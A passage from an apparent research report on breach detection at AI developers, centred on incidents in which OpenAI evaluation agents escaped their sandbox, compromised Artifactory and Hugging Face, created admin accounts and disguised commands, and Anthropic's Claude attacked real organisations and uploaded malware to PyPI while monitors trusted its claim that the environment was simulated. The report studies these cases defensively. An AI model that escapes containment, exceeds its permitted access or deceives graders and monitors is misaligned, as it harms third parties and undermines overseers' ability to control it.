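The agents continued for another week, until their traffic crashed Artifactory late on July 4. After an alert on July 5, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created and add-ons that let the agents run commands on the service. The responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. On July 6, they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

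OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. At 12:06 a.m. on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents again reached an outside website, through a different, previously unknown flaw. They got into Hugging Face's production systems early on July 11 and stayed until July 13 without OpenAI noticing. At 12:03 p.m. on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual account activity on Artifactory, and at 5:37 p.m. responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced its models' role on July 21.

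| Date | What happened | Days until the July 19 alert | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team sees signs around this time | 54 | Escalation |
| June 27 | On-call staff investigate an alert and let the run continue | 22 | Action |
| July 5 | Responders find an administrator-level compromise, and evaluations resume two days later | 14 | Action, in part |
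| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | 11 | Alert |
| July 11 | Agents first compromise Hugging Face | 8 | Alert |

OpenAI could report very different dwell times for this intrusion, depending on which event it counts as detection. Measured from May 26, the dwell time is 54 days to the alert that led to the shutdown, 40 days to the July 5 incident, and 32 days to the June 27 alert. If the internal team's observation in late May counts as detection, it is close to zero. An outsider who saw only the near-zero figure would think the response had been excellent.

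### Where the chain broke

Logging worked fairly well. OpenAI could later date the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to April 20 and give the times of dozens of events to the minute, so useful records had survived for about three months. However, Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the ag transcripts they evaluated, an agent had at some point made one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both may be right, since a log can accurately record a command that differs from the one the machine ran, which would still mislead an investigator who relied on it.

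Escalation was worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board. Yet an internal team had seen agents using it in late May, and the responders to the June 27 alert had described it correctly that day. A shared record of past Artifactory alerts, which somebody checked whenever a new one came in, could have given the leaders this information with very little effort.

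The decision on June 27 is the clearest failure to act. The alarm had worked and the responders had found the right cause. Stopping one evaluation would presumably have been far less disruptive than stopping a training run, and it would have come two days before the agents first ran their own commands on Artifactory. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack things, so a network scan looked like expected behavior. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July intrusion, because the agents later found another way out, but it would have given someone a reason to ask how they had reached the network.

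The response on July 5 was much better. The team acted within hours, kept the evidence and fixed the flaw it had found. But two days later, it let the same kind of agents return to the same kind of test with access to the same service. The preserved storage probably contained many of the agents' messages, but if anyone read them before the restart, the leaders in charge did not learn what they meant. This looks like the superficial search that NIST's guide warns about. The repairs worked for a while. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, though these attempts were also a warning. OpenAI now plans controls that alert staff when something tries to get around its network restrictions, even if the attempt fails.

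After July 8, alerting was the weak step in OpenAI's response. OpenAI already ran its reasoning monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had posted on the new message board by July 13. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

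The July 19 alert came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, some of them with key material that earlier agents had left behind. The intrusion into Hugging Face never set off OpenAI's alarms. OpenAI found it while investigating something else.

Runs began to stop 5 hours and 34 minutes after that alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar data) from a cloud service, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took full control of a machine that ran Artifactory and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted nearly 13 hours after the alert. In the first 5 hours and 34 minutes, a thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could have copied 2.5 terabytes, more than the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples.

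June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on a weekend. OpenAI doesn't mention staffing as a factor, and the timing may be a coincidence, but an assessor would want to know who was on duty each day and how senior they were.

### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI. The agents entered its production systems on Saturday, July 11, and it cut off their access on Monday, July 13. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later corrected its description of how long the intrusion lasted. The whole recovered campaign took about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. For the rest of that time, the agents were still working elsewhere and Hugging Face had little chance of seeing them.

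Hugging Face's disclosure of July 16 credits AI-assisted detection. The company uses a language model to separate real signals in its security telemetry from daily noise, and several signals taken together revealed the compromise. However, the company's later technical timeline shows that warnings were missed. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of the security system produced signals during the attack, but their severity ratings stayed too low and nobody combined them in time. Rob T. Lee's piece for SANS adds that the early probes were individually too weak to trigger escalation.

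These accounts are consistent if the correlation worked but came late. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that it did so on Monday, or on Sunday at the earliest. If so, most of the two and a half days passed before detection, and containment was fairly quick. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It doesn't say how long paging took before, but the wording suggests that the earlier alerting was weaker on weekends.

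To find out what the intruders had done, the investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to Hugging Face's own summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Much of this evidence came from logs on a machine at another provider, which the agents had used as their base. Hugging Face managed to retrieve some of these logs while it was fighting off the intrusion, and matched them with its own records. This was lucky, because a careful human intruder would be much less likely to leave logs where the victim could get them.

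The agents had also encoded much of what they took. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out the encoding with a model they ran themselves, because commercial models had refused the job. If they had relied on the simple search, they would have trusted a list of passwords to change that was missing most of the stolen ones. Hugging Face was partly protected against this mistake because it had also begun to replace credentials as a precaution, whether or not it knew they had been stolen.

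Hugging Face eventually determined fairly precisely what the agents had reached. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym. The agents had read an internal database but never changed it, and network records ruled out a bulk copy. According to OpenAI's report, they also downloaded four private code repositories. A developer would need roughly this kind of answer after a suspected theft of weights, and producing it took several independent sets of records.

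Hugging Face took about two days to detect the intrusion and OpenAI took 54, but these times are a poor measure of how much better Hugging Face's detection is, because the companies faced different circumstances. Hugging Face faced an outsider who was stealing passwords from its production systems. OpenAI's intruders were harder to recognise because they were the company's own test programs, which had permission to run code and use Artifactory. However, OpenAI also had an advantage, because its staff had seen the agents misbehave three times before July 8, while Hugging Face's staff had no such warning.

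### How matching credentials joined the two investigations

When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI evidently did not yet suspect its own agents, even though it had dealt with a break-in by such agents less than two weeks earlier.

The companies discovered the link between their incidents when OpenAI made a routine request to Hugging Face. While investigating the July 19 alert, OpenAI's responders found an account on another company's storage service where the agents had stashed files. They preserved the files, found Hugging Face credentials among them on July 20, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in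 *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed this exchange from OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference.

A credential of this kind is typically a long random string, so two companies are very unlikely to find the same one by chance. The match could still have been misleading, because a leaked credential can reach several attackers. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account, which made separate attackers a much less likely explanation.

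OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face discovered the server address. If Hugging Face had the address by July 17, the companies could have made the connection in their first conversation by comparing technical details. That would have been three days earlier than they did, and before the agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure on July 19. A developer that hears about a breach at a partner should therefore ask for the addresses, accounts and file names the partner has found and search its own logs for them, even if it thinks of itself only as a possible victim.

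The same method could help after a theft of model weights. The thief has to store the weights somewhere, and the company hosting that storage, or another victim of the same thief, may have evidence that the developer lacks. OpenAI was able to use the match because its responders had saved the contents of the storage account before cleaning it up.

### Was it a failure of incident response?

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published by the security advisory firm IANS, quotes criticism of OpenAI from several security practitioners who work with the firm. Jake Williams argues that OpenAI's security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting Artifactory and still failed to add monitoring that would detect the next attempt, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit thinks the postmortem makes OpenAI look worse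 than before, and objects that it gives other defenders hardly any practical advice.

Journalists reached similar conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) calls the monitoring inadequate and notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) find the limits of the outside investigation even more alarming than the incident.

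OpenAI defends its response by citing hindsight and by arguing that the agents behaved in new ways that did not fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, so the right response required several specialist teams that had no common procedure. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says "should have" and lists weaknesses in escalation and response among the causes of the incident. In a later update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI adds that it initially understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later as one result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

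The novelty argument is persuasive for late May. Few security teams would have had a procedure for an AI agent that leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file, and the team that saw the note may have thought it more curious than dangerous. The argument is much less persuasive for the two later decisions, because a network scan from inside a restricted environment is a long-established warning sign and an administrator account that no employee created is a clear sign of compromise. Treating the incident mainly as a security issue should, if anything, have made the response to these signs stricter. An ordinary security team that found such an account on July 5 would want to know how it had been used over the previous nine days before switching the system back on.

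Williams is therefore right about the period after July 5, at least on the published facts. By then OpenAI knew which service the agents were attacking and that they had succeeded once. It could have kept the evaluations off for another week, or restarted them with someone watching Artifactory's outbound traffic. "Negligence" is harder to judge, because it depends on what the people involved knew and considered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Readers can't tell whether the on-call staff on June 27 lacked the authority to stop the run, feared annoying the researchers, or thought the scan was harmless. Each explanation would need a different remedy. Axios reports that several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents,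 so the answer may still become public.

### What OpenAI has promised to change

OpenAI's best-known promise is the 30-minute rule, under which staff pause the activity unless they can show that a serious alert is false. On June 27, the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it even if they had diagnosed the problem correctly, because the alert was genuine.

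The rule could also have made a large difference on July 19. If OpenAI had paged its staff within 30 minutes of the 12:03 alert and they had used their full 30 minutes, the runs would have stopped by about 1:03 p.m. That is an hour and 40 minutes before the recorded theft of the 956 secrets and more than four and a half hours before the first runs stopped.

The rule belongs to OpenAI's system for monitoring agents' reasoning, but the alerts of June 27 and July 19 both came from a cybersecurity tool, so the rule as written might not have applied to either. OpenAI is also developing a list of escalation triggers meant to include security signals, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. Those triggers would fill the gap if they carried the same deadline.

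Other changes correspond closely to what went wrong:

- **Who decides:** the new procedure will specify who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The last of these matters because of July 7.
- **Who takes part:** it will name the safety and security teams that must join the response, so that knowledge like the May observation has a better chance of reaching the people in charge.
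- **How to stop:** OpenAI is building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, and to stop a run automatically if the people it pages don't answer.
- **What to watch:** all research environments will get the same basic monitoring, and more machines will get sensors that detect suspicious behaviour.

Many of these measures were still under development when OpenAI published them on August 26. The automatic stop would be especially useful at night and on weekends, but a false alarm could end an expensive experiment while its owner is asleep. If that happens often, researchers will press for looser thresholds. OpenAI showed that it was willing to accept some disruption by pausing reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

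Replaying the June 27 alert would be a good first test of the new procedure. The testers could scan the research network from inside an evaluation on a Saturday, without warning the people on call, and measure how long the run continues. If the staff let it run again, the problem is probably that they don't feel entitled to stop it, and more monitoring would not help.

### What the case shows about the theft of weights

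OpenAI's report describes no theft of model weights. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the report gives no sign that they looked for weights. But it doesn't explain whether any of the 956 secrets could have opened the storage where OpenAI keeps its weights. In its summary, the company lists tighter control of access to weights among its new safeguards, without linking this to anything the agents did.

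The amounts of data were also far too small to test an alarm for stolen weights. The largest download for which OpenAI gives a size was a 731-megabyte file, about 0.04% of a two-terabyte model, and it went into OpenAI's environment. An alarm that isn't triggered by such a file might still go off if a terabyte left. It is more worrying that agents had some form of outside access for 40 days, from May 26 to July 5. A thief with similar access could have removed two terabytes in that time by sending 50 gigabytes a day. It is unknown whether Artifactory could have carried that much unnoticed, or whether the weights were reachable from it.

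The case probably makes OpenAI look less ready for theft by an outsider than it is. Staff might well have reacted at once to an outside hacker scanning the network, because there would have been no innocent explanation. They might have been slower to react to a dishonest engineer, who, like the agents, already has permission to use the machines and can make strange activity look like part of a legitimate experiment. The advice of June 27 suggests that a plausible link to somebody's research may have been enough to let such activity continue.

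In another way, the case was easier than a theft would be. OpenAI found that the agents tried to deceive the software that graded them but made little effort to hide from human reviewers. They also crashed an important service. A patient thief would try to hide from reviewers and avoid causing an outage. If the staff needed an outage to discover an administrator account that had existed for nine days, they would probably have taken even longer to find a careful intruder's account.

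By July 23, during the clean-up, OpenAI had reported that all work with the affected family of models had stopped, and it had locked the weights away. On July 29 it found another checkpoint from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic, and shut that down too. The whole company was supposed to be looking for these checkpoints by then, so the six-day delay suggests that OpenAI's inventory of model weights was incomplete.

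## Who noticed other breaches at AI developers, and how long did it take?

Apart from the July intrusion, the best-documented breaches at AI developers were discovered through a tip or a deliberate search more often than through an alarm. None was a confirmed theft of model weights, but they give some idea of how long a developer might take to notice such a theft and how much of it the developer could reconstruct afterwards.

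### Anthropic's search of its own records

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Reviewers soon saw signs that Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, and the company stopped all such tests that day. By July 24, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest dated from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months.

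In each test, Claude had to find secret text on a fictional company's network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had left a connection open. In one case, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's security systems removed the program after about an hour, but nobody seems to have traced it to Anthropic. When Anthropic began contacting the three victims on July 27, the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

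Anthropic later reported that each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene. But for most evaluations, the company had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If, hypothetically, it had sampled 1% of transcripts at random, it would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs now known to have gone wrong.

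Anthropic could still reconstruct the incidents because it had kept transcripts of Claude's commands and written reasoning, a record that a human thief would not leave. Its staff searched 141,006 runs and found the three incidents within two days.

The search was quick but incomplete. Anthropic had looked only at runs it believed could have had internet access, and used an AI agent to find them. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff discovered another set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. An investigator looking for stolen weights could make the same mistake by searching only the servers that are supposed to hold checkpoints.

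Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. That is fairly good evidence that few similar incidents remain. If the search had a 50% chance of finding each one, it would have found all four just 6% of the time. However, the people who designed the search already knew what the four looked like, so it might do worse on a different kind of incident.

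Anthropic also used the transcripts to correct its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that Claude had tended to disregard signs that the internet was real, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

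Some of Anthropic's new monitors had the same weakness. When the company tested the monitors on the old incidents, those that can block an action in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI incident because they accepted Claude's written claim that its environment was simulated. An alarm based on network traffic would not have depended on Claude's explanation.

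### Nineteen months of uploads at Google

A Google investigator also accepted an explanation too readily in 2023. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, had access to confidential information about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. He began copying it to a personal account on May 21, 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

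Ding pasted text and screenshots into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. The Wire China, which covered his trial, reports that the pasting removed the author and folder details that Google's monitoring software used to recognise sensitive files. The software that tracked uploads and downloads also recorded about six million events a day. Google also failed to notice that, in December 2023, an intern was scanning Ding's badge at the office while his laptop was connecting from China.

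Early that month, Google's security staff did notice that Ding had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected he planned to leave and recruit colleagues. On December 8, an investigator interviewed Ding, who was in China, by video. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. By then, Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

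The alert was right, and Google already had records showing how serious the problem was. Three weeks later, investigators checked the activity logs from Ding's laptop and found hundreds of earlier uploads. If someone had checked the logs before the interview, Ding's answers would have mattered much less. The delay also gave him time to download the stolen files to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he did this less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so Google had already closed the case by then.

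*Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reported that Google learned, three days after Ding resigned, that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. This tip from an outsider finally exposed him. Google suspended his network access within about an hour but left his laptop working, and the next morning he deleted thousands of PDFs from it before Google locked it remotely. The deletion did little damage to the investigation because the logs had recorded both it and the uploads. A developer's containment procedure should still cover a suspect's devices as well as his accounts.

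The tip came 587 days, or about 19 months, after the first upload. If Google had kept only 90 days of logs, they would have gone back to the end of September 2023. The uploads in the original indictment ended on May 2, so investigators would have missed all of them.

Investigators learned less about what happened to the files afterwards. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anyone, but he could have shown them to someone on his own computer without leaving a trace in Google's logs.

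A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, a judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On September 1, he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, fined $2,500 and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

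Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". His criticism is harder to dismiss because the theft went unnoticed for 19 months even though the judge found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. A more careful thief might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

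The case is better evidence about the theft of algorithmic insights than about the theft of weights, because the files were so small. Prosecutors counted just over 1,200 documents. Even at 5 megabytes each, they would total about 6 gigabytes, or 0.3% of a two-terabyte model.

### A recorder behind a television

OpenAI found a suspected spy much sooner, because a team was already looking for hidden devices. Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that OpenAI's surveillance specialists swept an executive conference room on September 30, 2026, and found a recorder plugged into the back of a television. RAND recommends such sweeps at SL3 and above. The FBI alleges that an OpenAI engineer planted the device and had been asking a chatbot how to build and install one since September 24. If he planted it after he started asking, it was in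 place for at most six days.

OpenAI called the FBI, which arrested the engineer on October 9. Before the arrest, the company suspended his network access, took his equipment, put him on leave and barred him from parts of the office. Yet on October 5, a camera filmed him back in the conference room, checking behind the television. Forlini calls this a breakdown in security. It may have been one, but it isn't clear when each restriction took effect, and OpenAI was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The footage also gave investigators evidence connecting a person to the device.

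On October 13, two weeks after the discovery and with the investigation still under way, OpenAI said it had no indications that the engineer had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak by then. The engineer had joined around July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026), so OpenAI would need about 15 months of complete access logs to rule out that he stole weights.

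Prosecutors have also described frequent messages between the engineer and a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, not espionage, and the charge remains unproven. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's team did well to find a device designed to avoid detection. But a bag he left elsewhere in the office allegedly held a second recorder, and searchers found similar components at his home. Investigators would need to establish whether he had used other devices that the sweeps missed.

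### Breaches with missing dates

In its May 13, 2026, statement about the malicious TanStack npm software, OpenAI didn't say when the breach began, when the company noticed it, or who noticed it. The breach's dwell time could have been an hour or several weeks.

The statement gives more detail about the damage. The malware infected two employees' computers and stole credentials from some of the internal code repositories those employees could reach. The repositories also held certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company reviewed past uses of the certificates and found no unexpected software signed with them, which suggests that useful records had survived. It also said it had confirmed that only credentials had left the repositories, a stronger claim than finding no evidence of further theft. OpenAI didn't mention model weights specifically, though it found no evidence that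 anyone had compromised its production systems or intellectual property.

After an earlier incident, OpenAI had begun installing settings that would have blocked the malicious software, but it had not yet installed them on these two computers.

The same family of attacks also hit Mistral AI, a French developer. Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that a criminal group was offering about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for sale. The article gives little detail, and criminals may exaggerate what they have. An offer like this can alert a victim to a theft that its own monitoring missed, but a state that wants to use a stolen model in secret would not advertise it.

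In July 2024, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data, and they didn't tell the FBI, because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

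That belief may have been right, but the FBI might have had information about the hacker that OpenAI lacked. The case also shows that a frontier developer can detect a theft of technical secrets and choose not to announce it. The public learned of the theft at OpenAI from a journalist more than a year later.

### How these delays compare with other industries

The median dwell time in investigations by the response firm Mandiant was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. These workers are probably the closest match in the figures to a dishonest employee at an AI developer.

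Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the other 14%. Many of those attackers were extortionists, whereas a thief who wants to use a model quietly would not tell the victim. Excluding the cases where the attacker told the victim, outsiders noticed first about 40% of the time. According to an article reposted by longform.social, the median dwell time was 25 days when an outsider detected the breach and nine days when the victim did.

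Ding's uploads stayed hidden for nearly five times as long as Mandiant's median for espionage. OpenAI took 54 days to reach the alert that ended the July intrusion, which is longer than the overall median but shorter than the espionage median. Its sweep team was probably faster than both medians. Anthropic's delays of three months or more are harder to compare because each run ended within a day and a half, so Claude was not inside the victims' systems for the whole delay.

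These comparisons are rough. Mandiant's sample includes only organisations that discovered a breach and hired Mandiant, and its statistics put complicated cases into simple categories. Ding's case could count as an internal discovery because Google's staff noticed his uploads before the outsider did, but Google would apparently have let him leave if it had not received the tip.

Mandiant's findings on log retention are easier to apply. Intrusions using the stealthy BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that companies that keep logs for only 90 days can't see how such an intruder got in. Google and Anthropic avoided this problem in the cases above because their records went back far enough.

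### Does the lack of reported thefts mean that nobody has stolen a model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the later cases described here don't include one. This does not necessarily mean that developers' defences are working, because a theft becomes public only if somebody detects it and somebody then discloses it.

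Suppose that three thefts have taken place. Each had a 30% chance of detection and, once detected, a 50% chance of publication. The numbers are invented. Each theft then had a 15% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none did is:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61

If three thefts had happened, the public record would therefore still contain none about 61% of the time. This makes the absence of reported thefts only weak evidence against theft. Someone who initially thought three thefts and no thefts were equally likely should lower the probability of three thefts from 50% to about 38%.

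The chance that a detected theft becomes public may be much higher than 50%, since employees talk to journalists, as the story of the 2023 forum breach suggests. But even if every detected theft became public, there would be about a 34% chance that three thefts all stayed hidden, because nobody can leak a theft that nobody has noticed. Better detection makes a much bigger difference. With a 90% chance of detection and a 90% chance of publication, that chance falls below 1%. A developer's silence is therefore far more reassuring if it has repeatedly caught realistic red teams than if it has never tested its detection.

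The calculation also treats the thefts as independent, which understates the chance that none becomes public. If one state stole three models by the same method, a developer that missed the first theft would probably miss the others. In the extreme case, where either all three thefts become public or none does, that chance rises to 85%.

More than 21 months passed between Ding's first upload and his public indictment, so a theft from early 2026 could easily still be undetected, or known only to the developer and the police. The lack of publicly known thefts is therefore least informative about the most recent models, which are the most worth stealing. It is more informative about theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom.

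The known cases can't be used to estimate the real probabilities, because they include only breaches that somebody detected and made public. They do give some idea of what detection depended on. In the table, "unknown" means the company has not disclosed the information.

| Case | First access | Detection | Who noticed | Evidence that survived | What the evidence ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
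| Google, Ding's uploads | May 21, 2022 | Alert in early December 2023, tip on December 29 | Security staff, then an outsider | Laptop activity logs covering the early uploads | Little about what he did with the files |
| OpenAI, staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Access to the systems that hold the models, according to press reports |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | Staff gathering transcripts for METR | Transcripts | Probably most other incidents as severe |
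| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | July 23–24, 2026 | Staff, after OpenAI's disclosure | Transcripts | Any attempt by Claude to copy itself out |
| OpenAI, malicious npm software | Unknown | By May 13, 2026 | Unknown | Records of repository access and app signing | Theft of anything except credentials from the repositories, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, recording device | Probably September 24–30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | OpenAI's sweep team | The device and camera footage | Nothing conclusively; OpenAI had no indication of weight theft |

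## How prepared are neoclouds and other compute providers?

A developer that trains on rented clusters depends partly on another company to notice if its model is stolen. The provider owns the network that a stolen copy would cross, and it may hold the only complete record of what left. Little public evidence shows how well neoclouds would detect a theft. They describe their monitoring and response plans but publish no results, and independent testers have found basic mistakes at a number of them. However, the best-documented failure happened at Microsoft rather than at a neocloud, and a customer discovered it.

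### Who watches which layer

Providers rent out clusters in two main ways. In a bare-metal rental, the developer gets whole physical servers and runs its own software on them. In a managed cluster, the provider also runs the control plane, the software (usually Kubernetes) that assigns jobs to machines. The two overlap; for example, CoreWeave uses bare-metal machines for its managed clusters, according to *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of cloud providers by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

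Providers divide the work in documents called shared responsibility models. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for managed clusters at its partner companies, assigns the operator everything from the building up to the host's operating system and the control plane, and assigns the tenant the applications that run on top. These documents mostly cover who maintains and secures each part, with much less on who keeps the evidence. The table shows the likely division of telemetry, inferred from several such documents and from how the equipment works, though a contract can change any of it. The management controller is a small separate computer in each server that can switch the server off or reinstall its software.

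| Layer | Who holds the telemetry on bare metal | Who holds it on a managed cluster | Who can stop a theft there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Guards |
| Network | Provider | Provider | Provider, or the developer for its own machines |
| Management controller | Provider | Provider | Provider, by switching the server off |
| Host | Developer | Both, depending on the settings | Either |
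| Container | Developer | Developer, but the provider has the control-plane records | Either |
| Storage | Whoever runs the storage system | Provider | Either, by revoking access |
| Accounts | Each company, for its own staff | Each company, for its own staff | Each company, for its own staff |

Frontier developers generally choose bare metal and give the provider's operators only read-only access, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026). This protects the weights from the provider's staff but also makes those staff unlikely to notice a thief on the host, so the developer has to watch for one itself. The developer still can't see what happens on the management controllers, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that an intruder who controls them can reach many servers at once.

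On a managed cluster, the provider has more ways to intervene, but it may have built them for other purposes. According to CoreWeave's guide to what it manages, updated in December 2026, its software automatically "cordons" a machine with a serious hardware fault. Cordoning keeps new jobs off the machine, but a program already copying a checkpoint would keep running. To stop it, somebody would have to kill the job or cut its connection.

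Some logs exist only if the customer has arranged to collect them. Under Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Crusoe collects logs from individual machines only if the customer has installed an extra program, and the customer must collect its own application logs. A developer that didn't install the program might not discover that the machine logs are missing until an investigation. Akamai's *Shared responsibilities* sets a clearer boundary for audit logs. Akamai generates and stores them until it delivers them to the customer, who must protect them from then on.

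### The breach that a customer noticed

In 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. The victims included 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts.

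The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on June 15, a month after the earliest known access. Its analysts had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The licence alone would not have been enough, because few organisations with the log analysed it in detail. State's team had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access.

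State could see the intruder but could not shut it out, because the key belonged to Microsoft. By the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, eight days after State's report. The group had taken data from the Commerce Department on June 21. A developer could be in the same position if someone stole its provider's administrator credentials.

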